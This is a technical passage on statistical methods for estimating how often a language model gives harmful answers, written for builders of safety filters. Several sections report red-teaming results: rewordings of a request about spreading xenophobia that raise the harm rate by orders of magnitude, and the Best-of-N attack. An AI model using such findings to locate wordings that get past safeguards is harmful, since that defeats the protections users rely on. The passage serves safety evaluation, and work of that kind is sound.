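Pooling narrows the uncertainty a lot, perhaps more than it should. After five clean draws, the updated distribution puts 95% of its weight below 0.06, whereas the exact bound is 0.45. The difference comes entirely from the other prompts. If they are mostly cooking questions and this one is a request for song lyrics, the 0.06 is misleading, so it makes sense to fit a separate prior for each kind of request. The prior also determines the outcome when an estimate is close to the threshold. The estimate of 0.01 after five clean draws equals a threshold of 0.01, but a Beta(0.05, 4.95) prior would have halved the estimate to 0.005.

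### Drawing from a riskier model and reweighting

Some builders need to estimate probabilities far below 0.01. If users can try a prompt 1,000 times and the builder wants at most a 1% chance of harm across all tries, p must be about 0.00001 or lower. Showing that with plain sampling takes about 300,000 draws for a single prompt, none of them harmful.

Importance sampling gets at small probabilities with fewer draws. The builder samples from a different model, called the proposal, that produces harmful answers more often, and then corrects for the difference. Let P(y) be the probability that the target model writes answer y to the prompt, Q(y) the probability that the proposal does, and h(y) the judge's verdict. Multiplying and dividing by Q(y) changes nothing:

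p = Σ P(y) h(y) = Σ Q(y) · [P(y)/Q(y)] · h(y).

The right-hand side is an average over the proposal's answers, so the builder can estimate it by drawing n answers from Q, giving each harmful one the weight w(y) = P(y)/Q(y) and each harmless one zero, and taking the mean. This estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the target can.

Suppose the true harm probability is 0.001 and the proposal gives harmful answers 20% of the time. In the ideal case the proposal makes every harmful answer 200 times as likely, so each has a weight of 1/200, or 0.005. With 500 draws, about 100 are harmful, and the estimate is 0.005 × 100/500 = 0.001. Its standard error is

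0.005 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 500) = 0.00009.

Plain sampling with 500 draws has a standard error of 0.0014, which is larger than p, and 61% of the time it produces no harmful output. It would need about 250 times as many draws to match.

Real proposals don't raise the probability of every harmful answer by the same factor, which can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose the target has two kinds of harmful answer, each with probability 0.0005. The proposal produces the first kind 19.99% of the time and the second only 0.01% of the time, so the first has a weight of 0.0025 and the second a weight of 5. With 500 draws, the standard error is 0.0022, larger than with plain sampling. In 95% of runs the second kind never appears, and the estimate is near 0.0005, half the true value, with nothing in the sample to suggest a problem.

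Long answers make uneven weights more likely. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, note that an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so modest differences accumulate. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% in the same direction on each of 200 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of about 17,000. A good proposal therefore has to produce harm often while staying close to the target model, and these aims conflict.

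### Checking the estimates against brute force

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful answer, and checked the method against their 10,000 ordinary samples per request from each of five models at temperature 1. The 313 requests came from StrongREJECT, a standard safety test, and had no jailbreak text added. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and answers scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

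In the plain draws, 74% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 64% of requests to Qwen 2.5 7B produced at least one harmful answer, compared with 1.6% for each model under greedy decoding. Judge errors could account for part of that, since a judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of safe requests. But the share was far lower for Phi-4 and Olmo 3 7B, so the judge can't have been flagging harmless answers at that rate for every model.

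The researchers used a less safe variant of each target model as the proposal, blended with the original to keep the importance weights from growing too large. They tried many settings on a tenth of the requests and used the one with the lowest estimated error for all 313. For every model, this setting gave estimates closer to the brute-force results than the fixed alternatives did. Estimates from 1,000 draws per request generally matched those from 10,000 plain draws. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer draws than plain sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities around 0.0001.

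That saving is much smaller than the factor of 250 in the ideal case above, which suggests that the weights were uneven. The saving also depends on how rare the behaviour is. The researchers ran the same comparison on two models for flattery and made-up facts, with 20 leading questions for each. Importance sampling did at least as well as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

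The researchers acknowledge that the brute-force figures are an imperfect standard. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.001, with an exact interval from 0.0005 to 0.0018. At p = 0.0001, 37% of requests would produce no harm in 10,000 draws, and the researchers left such requests out of the comparison. The rest would have an average brute-force estimate of 0.00016, which is 60% too high. There is no check on estimates below p = 0.0001, so the estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4 could be wrong by a large factor without anyone being able to tell.

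Yang and colleagues tested a related method on events whose probabilities they could establish independently, such as whether a given token appears in the output. For events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of repeated estimates fell within an average of 1.2 orders of magnitude of the truth, or a factor of 16. That is impressive for 128 draws per estimate (after a separate training step) on the small model GPT-2. But with errors this large, an estimate of 10⁻⁸ gives a builder little more than a rough order of magnitude.

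### The same request in other words

More efficient estimates let Angell and colleagues test how much p(x) depends on wording. They had another language model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary rewrites of each request that weren't meant to trick the target model. Grok-3 refused to rewrite four requests about biological hazards, which left 309. The rewrites mostly kept the meaning but often changed the harm probability by several orders of magnitude.

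The table shows one request, about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Its last two columns show a check by plain sampling on a subset of 100 requests. They give the share of those requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 100 draws, first with the original wording and then with the rewrite that had the highest estimate.

| Model | p, original wording | p, most harmful of 25 rewrites | Requests with harm in 100 draws, original | Same, most harmful rewrite |
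|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00000013 | 0.28 | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 0.00000093 | 0.19 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.0002 | 0.45 | 17% | 64% |

The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, so the third column may exaggerate the effect. The effect is still large in the plain-sampling check, which avoids this problem because the researchers drew new answers after choosing the rewrites.

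The k-attempt formula covers someone who resends the same text. For Llama and the original wording above, it gives a chance of about one in 80,000 of getting a harmful response in 100 attempts, but someone who happens on the worst rewrite has a 48% chance in two attempts. A filter that learns by treating similar prompts alike will also give all 26 wordings much the same score, although the target model responds to them differently. For a request like this one, the average over many wordings is probably more useful to the filter's builder than a precise estimate for any single wording.

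### From tested prompts to unseen ones

Once a builder has estimates for a sample of prompts, they can forecast the worst prompt among those still to come. Let F(τ) be the share of tested prompts with a harm probability of at most τ. If n new prompts come independently from the same source, the chance that at least one exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

If 1% of tested prompts have a harm probability above 0.3, for example, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the next 100 will too. Angell and colleagues tried this on their 7,725 rewrites, treating 30% as tested and 70% as new, and the forecasts were close at several values of τ. But this was an easy test. If they assigned rewrites individually, as their description suggests, nearly every request had some of its 25 rewrites in both groups, so the new prompts were rewordings of requests already tested.

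The formula can't forecast anything worse than the worst tested prompt, because F(τ) is 1 from there on. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of rare extremes such as record floods, can extrapolate further. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used it in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict how risky the riskiest of up to 90,000 prompts would be, from as few as 100 prompts. They assume that −log p for the top prompts shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

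Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has p = 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. The magnitude of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. If it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in prompts, it will be 2.67 for 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for 100,000, which correspond to harm probabilities of about 0.002 and 0.017. Extrapolating this way magnifies small errors in the inputs. If the second value had been 2 × 10⁻⁴, the last forecast would be 0.039 instead of 0.017.

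Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest values in each sample. On requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual worst case, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts was too low 72% of the time. They didn't test the forecasts on new prompts from a different source, and people trying to break a model will change their prompts as they learn.

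Most of these tests also replaced p with the probability that the model would write one exact harmful sentence, which the researchers chose for each substance. Computing this takes a single pass through the model and no sampling, but it leaves out every other harmful answer, including the same facts in a different order. The true p is at least as large as this figure and could be larger by many orders of magnitude. The researchers also measured the probability of one key word given the part of the sentence before it. That figure is higher, but it is relevant mainly if an attacker can write the start of the model's answer.

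A smaller check used 100 to 500 full answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku, each searched for the key word. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. This supports the forecasting method, but it doesn't show that the single sentence is a good estimate for any particular prompt.

### Searching the tree of possible answers

The fixed sentence is one path through a tree in which each branch is a possible next token with a known probability and each complete path is an answer. The harm probability p is the total probability of the harmful paths. There are too many paths to check them all, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten tokens. But the total probability of the harmful paths that a search finds is a lower bound on p.

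Nazeri and colleagues built their method on this. Their search uses the model's internal state to guess which branches lead to harm, and a bad guess can make the bound smaller but not invalid. They also stop following a path once it becomes harmful and count the whole branch as harmful, assuming that nothing the model writes afterwards can undo the harm. That assumption is reasonable when harm is defined by a forbidden word, but less so when a judge evaluates the answer as a whole.

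In one test on Llama 3.2 3B, the search established with a budget of 1,000 tokens that p was at least 4 × 10⁻⁷. Plain sampling with the same budget found nothing, so its lower limit was zero. But the bounds can be extremely loose. For a request to Llama 3.1 8B for ways to rob a bank, plain sampling found harm in 8.6% of answers, with an exact interval from 2.4% to 20.7%. The provable bound was 4 × 10⁻⁹, about 20 million times smaller than the sampled rate. (The judge here was a list of words such as "gun" and "tunnel", so some of those answers may have been harmless.)

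A lower bound can show that a prompt is risky enough to block, though a bound of 10⁻⁹ won't. To let a prompt through, the builder needs an upper bound. The same tree can provide one, because p can't exceed one minus the total probability of the harmless answers the search has completed. The upper bound would be useful only where a few stock refusals account for almost all the probability.

*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) limits the tree of possible responses so that all of it can be evaluated. The method keeps at most the two most likely tokens at each step and stops after eight steps, which leaves no more than 256 openings. A judge model labels each opening, and the probabilities of the harmful ones are added up to give the "bounded harm reachability". If the kept tokens hold at least 99% of the probability at every step, the openings cover at least 0.99⁸,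 or about 92%, of the total probability. This coverage is not guaranteed if the two most likely tokens hold less than 99% at any step.

Of four models that refused all 100 test requests under greedy decoding, Mistral 7B had a reachability score of 0.211, while the other three scored between 0.002 and 0.004. To test whether the scores track real harm, the researchers sampled 100 full answers to each of 540 prompts per model. The rank correlation between reachability and the sampled rate of harm was between 0.53 and 0.73, so reachability is a decent guide to which prompts to sample more, but a poor substitute for p. Eight tokens rarely contain any harm, so the judge is predicting how the answer will continue.

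### Nudging ordinary draws towards rare answers

Two other methods sample only from the target model but organise the draws differently. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrowed one from statistical physics. It starts with an ordinary answer, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. If the new answer scores higher on the property of interest, the method tends to keep it; otherwise it often returns to the old one. Repeating this produces a chain of answers that drifts towards the rare, high-scoring kind. The researchers know how strongly each chain favours high scores, so they can combine chains that favour them to different degrees and estimate the model's original probabilities.

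They tested it on a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, to estimate how often it would produce text that is very hard to read. With about 400 million tokens for each method, the chains reached outcomes orders of magnitude rarer than plain sampling could. But for the rarest outcomes, doubling the length of the chains changed some estimates by nearly their full size, so they treat those estimates as right to an order of magnitude at best.

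The method also needs a score that rises gradually. Readability does, but a yes-or-no harm verdict can't guide the chain until it has already found harm. When Yang and colleagues ran the method on their own events, it found none of those rarer than about one in 100,000. They attribute this to its small edits, which have trouble moving from one kind of answer to a very different one.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, generate many answers in parallel and shift sampling effort among them along the way. Suppose there are 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01. After a few tokens, 98 have begun to apologise and 2 have begun to comply. The method copies the compliant openings until there are 50 and thins the apologies to 50. Each group keeps its total weight, so each apology now has a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196 and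 each compliant opening 0.02/50 = 0.0004. If 10 of the 50 compliant answers end in harm and none of the apologies do, the estimate is 10 × 0.0004 = 0.004. With plain sampling, both of the original compliant answers would have ended harmlessly 64% of the time, giving an estimate of zero.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however one groups the partial answers. A poor grouping wastes effort and makes the estimate noisier, as does a lack of variety. In the example, all 50 compliant answers descend from just two openings. A builder who later changes the definition of harm can judge the same answers again and still get an estimate that is right on average. By contrast, a proposal built around the old definition might almost never produce the newly forbidden answers.

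The choice of method often depends on what the builder can see of the target model. The guarantees below all assume that the judge's verdicts are correct.

| Method | What it needs from the target model | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Complete answers | An exact confidence interval |
| Importance sampling | Token probabilities, and the weights to build a proposal | Right on average, if the proposal can write every harmful answer |
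| Probability of a fixed harmful sentence | Token probabilities for that sentence | A lower bound on p |
| Tree search | Token probabilities and internal state | A lower bound on p |
| Bounded reachability | Token probabilities | Known coverage of openings, unless the two-token limit cuts too much |
| Markov chain | The ability to continue a partial answer | Right in the limit of very long chains |
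| Weighted ensemble | The ability to continue a partial answer, and a score or internal state to group by | Right on average for any grouping |

When a commercial model returns only finished answers, a filter builder has to estimate harm probability by repeated sampling, with pooling to get better estimates from small samples. This is affordable for a few hundred important prompts at a threshold of 0.01, but not at 0.00001, where only someone with deeper access to the model can estimate the risk of a single prompt.

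## Allowing for judge errors and dividing the labelling budget

The confidence intervals for a single prompt assume that the judge never errs. When harm is rare, even a good judge can flag more harmless answers than harmful ones, and drawing more answers won't fix that. Human labels can fix it, but they are expensive. The builder therefore has to decide which answers people should read and how to divide the judged draws among the prompts.

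### From the recorded rate to the true rate

Let s be the judge's hit rate, the share of harmful answers it flags as harmful, and let f be its false-positive rate, the share of harmless answers it flags. If a fraction p of all answers are harmful, the judge flags a fraction

q = s·p + f·(1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

Statisticians call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests.

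Suppose s = 0.9, f = 0.01 and p = 0.001. Of 100,000 answers, 100 are harmful. The judge flags 90 of those and 999 harmless ones, so the recorded rate q is about 0.011, or about 11 times the true rate. About 92% of the "harmful" labels are false.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes an audit that found a similar problem in practice. People read 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful during attacks on four open models. They rated 1,437 (22%) harmful and 5,205 (78%) harmless. (The paper swaps these two percentages, but its other figures fit the counts.) One of the attacks, Best-of-N, samples up to 10,000 answers to slightly altered versions of a request, which gives the judge many chances to raise a false alarm. The researchers corrected for false alarms by multiplying each attack's success rate by the share of flags that were right. In one comparison, Best-of-N had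 the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it. The correction doesn't account for harm the judge missed, because nobody read the answers it had cleared.

### How well the builder must know the false-positive rate

With exact values of s and f, the formula recovers p = 0.001. In practice the builder has to estimate both from answers that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate. In the notation used here, it is

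[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + p²·s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²,

where n is the number of answers the judge labels, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful answers that people label to measure f and s.

With n = 100,000, m₀ = 1,000 and m₁ = 100, the standard error is 0.0036, more than three times the harm rate itself, and the corrected estimate is negative about 40% of the time. The middle term, which reflects uncertainty about f, accounts for 99% of the variance, so running the judge on more answers would barely reduce it. To cut the standard error to 0.0005, people would have to label about 110,000 harmless answers. They could get the same standard error by reading 4,000 random answers and counting the harmful ones.

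Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the correction beats a plain human count. The judge in this example meets it only if the harm rate is above about 1.4%, even with unlimited judged answers. In their test on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, none of seven model judges met the condition. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini met it.

The correction works even if the human-labelled set has a different share of harmful answers from the real traffic, so the builder can add known harmful answers to measure s. But s and f must be the same in the labelled set and the real traffic, and they may differ if the labelled answers came from another model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured s − f for a judge that marked biology answers right or wrong. It was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for answers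 from Gemma 3 12B. In one of the comparisons between the two models, using the same error rates for both made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence.

Fiedler recommends checking that s − f is large before trusting a corrected estimate. This check is sensible when both outcomes are common, but it isn't enough when harm is rare. The judge in the worked example has a high s − f of 0.89, but the correction still fails because f is ten times p. If the builder reuses an f of 0.005 from an older model when the true value is 0.01, the corrected rate is 0.0066, nearly seven times the true rate.

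*Catching One in Five* (2026) discusses a batch of conversations in which the judge reported no failures, and points out that no formula can then bound the true failure rate without human labels. The model may be safe, or the judge may be missing the model's failures.

### When the judge repeats its mistakes

An average false-positive rate of 0.01 could mean a small risk of error on every prompt, or frequent errors on a few. Suppose the judge wrongly flags half the answers to 2% of prompts and never wrongly flags answers to the rest. If one of those 2% has p = 0, 20 draws will produce about 10 flags and 2,000 draws about 1,000. Subtracting the average f hardly changes the result, and the corrected estimate settles at 0.55. More draws narrow the interval around 0.55, even though the true value is 0.

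If ρ is the correlation between the judge's errors on two draws from the same prompt, n draws average out those errors only as well as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent draws would. Here ρ is about 0.5, so twenty draws count as two, and no number of draws counts for much more than that.

Errors of this kind are likely, because judges tend to misread particular styles of answer. For *SARSteer* (2025), a study of a defence for models that take audio input, annotators labelled 500 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge missed 3 of 186 harmful answers and flagged 43 of 314 harmless ones. In all 43, the model clearly refused and then discussed the topic harmlessly, for example by explaining why the request was dangerous. If a target model usually refuses a certain prompt that way, the judge may repeatedly flag its harmless answers to that prompt.

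Any interval for a corrected rate should allow for uncertainty in s and f. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a model to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar, resampled whole papers rather than single pairs 10,000 times and drew new values of s and f each time. A filter builder could easily adapt this method by resampling whole prompts.

### Having people read the flagged answers

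People can remove the judge's false alarms by reading every answer it flags. In the example with 100,000 draws, they would read 1,089 flagged answers and find 90 that are harmful, which gives a rate of 0.0009 with a standard error of about 0.0001. This takes far fewer labels than labelling 4,000 random answers and gives a more precise estimate, although it leaves out the 10 harmful answers the judge missed.

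To account for harmful answers the judge misses, people can also read a random 2% of the unflagged answers, about 1,980, and count each harmful one they find as 50. The estimate is right on average whatever the judge's error rates are, and its standard error is 0.00024. If the same total of about 3,070 human labels were used on answers drawn at random from the full set, the standard error would be 0.00057. However, in 82% of such audits people will find none of the ten missed answers, and the estimate will be slightly low.

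*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops a more refined method in which, again, random audits make the estimate valid and the judge affects only how many human labels are needed. The method's estimates stayed valid in tests with biased judges, with judges whose errors had a correlation of 0.82, and with judges that all failed on the same 8% of cases.

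Human readers make mistakes too. If they wrongly confirm 5% of the 999 false alarms, they add about 50 answers to the 90 real ones, making the estimate more than 50% too high. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct for this when the readers' error rates are known and their errors are independent of the judge's. Independence is doubtful for borderline answers, because the readers and the judge probably both make more mistakes on them.

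### A second judge or a stricter definition

A second model judge costs much less than a human reader. Suppose both model judges have s = 0.9 and f = 0.01, and the builder counts an answer as harmful only if both flag it. If their errors are independent, only 11% of the joint flags are false. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, 87% are false, which is only slightly better than the 92% from one judge.

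A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for the strongest models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better answer in each of many pairs, 300 of which came from a safety dataset. On those 300, the errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.60, so by the formula above the three judges counted as 1.4 independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges from seven model families counted as 2.2 independent ones on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would almost always have been right. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the nine judges and independent ones.

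Kohli concludes that no panel of current models can be worth more than about 2.6 votes, but bases this limit on one set of judges and one kind of question. Hossain and colleagues exceeded it by mixing strong and weak models. On the safety pairs, six frontier judges were worth 2.0 votes. Adding five small open models raised this to 3.1 and the majority's accuracy from 67% to 71%. A second judge is therefore more useful if it is a different kind of model from the first, even if somewhat less accurate.

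*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a less encouraging result: on a balanced sample of answers that one judge had flagged, four other safety judges did little better than chance at separating real harm from false alarms. They may still be useful in general, because the sample left out the plain refusals that the first judge had correctly cleared. But a second judge would have to sort flagged answers like these.

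A stricter definition of harm can remove a whole class of errors. For the judge in the *SARSteer* study, the instructions could count an answer as harmful only if it contains material that would help someone do harm, whatever topic it discusses. The definition also has to cover partial answers. In an audit for *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 answers and, after discussing their disagreements, still classed 108 as ambiguous or partial. The researchers had deliberately included many hard cases, so the usual share is lower. Changing the definition also changes p itself, so the builder should choose a new definition because it fits the policy better, and then judge the old answers again.

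### Why one draw per prompt gives the best average

Suppose the builder has a budget of T judged draws and wants to estimate the average harm rate over a large pool of prompts. They pick N prompts at random and take m draws from each, so T = N·m. For now, assume a perfect judge.

The result depends on which prompts they happened to pick and on which answers those prompts happened to produce. Let B be the variance of p(x) between prompts, and let W be the average of p(x)(1 − p(x)), which is the variance of a single draw around its own prompt's rate. The choice of prompts adds B/N to the variance of the estimate, and the randomness of the draws adds W/(N·m). Since N = T/m, the total is

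B/N + W/(N·m) = (m·B + W) / T.

This is smallest when m = 1. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same formula for a different measurement and also concludes that one response per prompt is best.

The table uses a budget of 10,000 draws and harm probabilities that follow the Beta(0.1, 4.9) distribution, whose mean is 0.02.

| Draws per prompt | Prompts | Standard error of the average |
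|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.0014 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.0018 |
| 20 | 500 | 0.0029 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.0059 |

Repeated judge mistakes strengthen the case for one draw, because they add to the variation between prompts.

The argument depends on new prompts being free. If finding and cleaning a prompt costs as much as c judged draws, the best number of draws per prompt is √(c·W/B). In the example W/B is 5, so if a prompt costs as much as 20 draws, the best number is 10.

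### Experiments on training with single labels

A filter's builder also wants a good classifier, and the evidence on how to train one from error-prone labels comes mostly from image and text labelling. *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) studied examples that each have one correct label, which workers sometimes get wrong. Its method trains a classifier, estimates each worker's accuracy from how often the worker agrees with the classifier, and then retrains with more weight on the reliable labels. The paper proves a bound on the classifier's error for a fixed number of labels. For two classes and equally accurate workers, the bound is lowest with one label per example if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. By the same formula, going from one label per example to three makes the bound 23% larger when workers are 90% accurate and 25% smaller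 when they are 70% accurate.

In their experiments, single labels gave the best results even with much worse workers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, one label per image gave the lowest error when only a fifth of the simulated workers knew the answers and the rest guessed. One label per image was also best on ImageNet, with 1.2 million simulated labels, and on a third dataset, with 35,000 real ones. But this depended on the method, because results on CIFAR-10 improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five when worker accuracy was estimated in a standard way that compares workers only with each other.

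Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, compared 12,000 texts labelled once with 4,000 labelled three times and settled by majority vote. The single labels gave better results for all three models on all four tasks. In detecting offensive language, the average score was 81.5 with single labels and 80.4 with majority votes. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, studied the related problem of deciding which of two classifiers is more accurate, and proved that the best use of a labelling budget is to label more examples once each.

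Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, found the opposite when labels were very noisy. One of their tasks resembles harm labelling because the outcome is random. A network was given two poker hands and the first three shared cards, and had to predict which hand was more likely to win. For each training label, they dealt the last two cards at random one or more times and recorded the more frequent winner. Networks trained on labels from single deals learned faster at first but ended up less accurate than those trained on labels from several deals. In a second experiment, which added artificial errors to the labels of handwritten digits, very noisy single labels sometimes stopped the network from learning at all.

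These results are weaker evidence against single draws than they seem. The digit experiments had only 60,000 images, so a larger budget could only add labels to the same images. The researchers also took no other steps to handle noise, and they scored only whether the network picked the likelier outcome. A majority vote helps the network do that, but it hides harm that a prompt yields only occasionally.

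Some questions do need repeated labels. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest labelling budget that gives repeatable test results when human raters disagree. The best design nearly always had more than ten ratings per item, and the extra ratings per item helped most with measures that depend on the whole spread of responses. The share of prompts that exceed a harm probability of 0.01 also depends on a spread, so a builder can't determine it from single draws.

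### A plan in two stages

A builder with 100,000 judged draws could divide them like this:

| Prompts | Draws each | Total draws | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, chosen at random | 300 | 30,000 | Validation only |
| 50,000 others | 1 | 50,000 | First round of training |
| 2,000 borderline ones from the 50,000 | 10 more | 20,000 | Accuracy near the threshold |

The builder should choose the 100 validation prompts before seeing any results. If harm probabilities follow the Beta distribution above, about 23 of these prompts will have a harm probability above 0.01. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.01, the judge will flag about 830 of the 30,000 validation draws, few enough for people to read them all.

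To find the borderline prompts, the builder trains a preliminary filter on half of the 50,000, uses it to score the other half, and then swaps the halves. With a blocking threshold of 0.01, prompts that score between 0.003 and 0.03 would be reasonable candidates. Ten draws per prompt are far too few to estimate the harm probability of any one prompt. But if the prompts' harm probabilities average 0.01, the 20,000 draws contain about 200 harmful answers, enough for the filter to learn how risky such prompts are as a group. If the builder can find 20,000 new prompts in the same range, one draw from each is better still.

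*Paved with True Intents* used a similar method to select prompts for its dataset. The researchers trained an ensemble (a group of classifiers whose predictions are combined) on part of an existing collection, used it to score the rest, and sent prompts with a predicted harm probability between 0.35 and 0.65 to human annotators. Of the selected prompts, 70% were labelled adversarial in the original collection, so the method does find disguised requests. A band around 0.5 suits intent labels, which sort prompts into two classes. But for a filter that blocks at a harm probability of 0.01, nearly all the prompts in that band would be far above the threshold.

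Chen and colleagues tested a different second stage. They labelled 10,000 texts once, trained a model, and bought two more labels for each of the 1,000 texts whose labels had the lowest probability under the model. This beat labelling 12,000 texts once by only 0.1 points on offensive language and 0.4 on a language inference task. It could make a harm filter worse, because the low-probability labels include the rare harmful draws. If a prompt with p = 0.05 gives a harmful answer first, two more draws will outvote it 90% of the time. The builder should average the draws instead of taking a majority vote.

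### The bias from rechecking only apparent harm

Taking extra draws only from prompts whose first answer was harmful biases the estimated harm rates. Suppose 10,000 prompts each have a harm probability of 0.02. The first draw is harmful for about 200 of them. If the builder takes nine more draws from each of the 200 and averages all ten, their estimated harm rate is 0.118 on average, about six times too high. The other 9,800 keep a recorded rate of zero, so the average over all 10,000 prompts is 0.0024, more than eight times too low.

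Two changes remove the bias. If a prompt's first draw led the builder to recheck it, the builder leaves that draw out of the estimate. The builder also rechecks a random 2% of the prompts that looked harmless and counts each as 50 prompts. Choosing which prompts to recheck by the preliminary filter's score avoids most of the bias, because that score comes from other prompts' draws.

With an imperfect judge, many of the rechecked prompts will be false alarms, and if the judge repeats its mistakes, nine more draws will seem to confirm them. The builder can save money by having a person read the first flagged answer before paying for more draws.

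## Training the filter on uncertain labels

Most prompts in the training set have only one judged draw, so their labels are zeros or ones, but the builder wants a filter that outputs probabilities. Standard training works well in this situation, but several techniques for noisy or unbalanced labels work badly because they treat unusual labels as mistakes or change how common harm appears to be.

### How zeros and ones teach a probability

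Training adjusts a filter to reduce its loss, which is a penalty for the gap between its scores and the labels. Let u be the filter's score for a prompt. The log loss, also called cross-entropy, is −ln u if the label is 1 and −ln(1 − u) if it is 0. Over many draws from a prompt with harm probability p, the average log loss is

−p ln u − (1 − p) ln(1 − u).

Its slope is (u − p) / (u(1 − u)), which is negative when u is below p and positive when u is above it, so the average loss is lowest at u = p. The squared loss, (label − u)², has the average

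p(1 − u)² + (1 − p)u² = (u − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is also lowest at u = p. Statisticians call a loss with this property proper. A builder who trains with a proper loss can use single draws as they are, without first estimating p for any prompt. In practice the repeated draws come from similar prompts, so the filter learns the average rate for prompts it can't tell apart. If the judge makes mistakes, it learns the recorded rate q(x).

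*Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) applies the same reasoning to classifiers that predict whether a language model will answer a question correctly. It chooses their settings by squared loss on individual right-or-wrong outcomes, because the classifiers should estimate the chance of success on one attempt.

Log loss is usually the better choice for a filter with a low threshold. If a prompt yields harm with probability 0.02, scores of 0.001 and 0.04 are off by about the same amount, so squared loss penalises them almost equally. Log loss, measured relative to its value at the correct score of 0.02, penalises 0.001 about six times as much as 0.04. At a threshold of 0.01, a score of 0.001 would let the prompt through, while 0.04 would correctly block it.

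### Averages and majority votes

Suppose a prompt has k draws, h of them harmful, and let r = h/k. The sum of the k log losses is

−h ln u − (k − h) ln(1 − u) = k × [−r ln u − (1 − r) ln(1 − u)].

The right-hand side is the loss for a single label of r with weight k. Training on the separate draws is therefore the same as training on their average, if each average is weighted by its number of draws. The squared loss gives the same result, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training.

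For a prompt with 3 harmful draws in 20, the average label is 0.15 and the majority vote is "safe". If the prompt's true harm probability is 0.15, a majority of 20 draws would be harmful only about four times in 100,000, so a filter trained on majority votes would learn a score near 0.00004 for such prompts.

*Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (2025) uses averages over several runs to predict a language model's accuracy, on the grounds that a single run is too unstable. This instability is a good reason to collect more runs per prompt when new prompts are scarce, but proper losses don't require more than one.

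Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, worked out how training on majority votes changes a classifier's probabilities. Their labels come from several annotators, but the same mathematics applies to several draws from a model. They assume that the log-odds of a positive label, ln(p/(1 − p)), are a weighted sum of an example's features. With enough examples, a classifier trained on all the labels recovers the right probabilities. Training on majority votes instead multiplies the log-odds by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of labels per example, so taking more draws per prompt makes the probabilities less accurate. A factor of 5, for example, turns a probability of 0.12 into 0.00005.

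They also found that when the assumed form of the probabilities is wrong, extra labels per example may stop helping a classifier trained on all the labels to separate the two classes, while a classifier trained on majority votes keeps improving. This is an argument for majority votes if the filter only has to decide whether a prompt's probability of harm is above 1/2. The argument is weak for a threshold of 0.01, because the majority-vote scores are still distorted.

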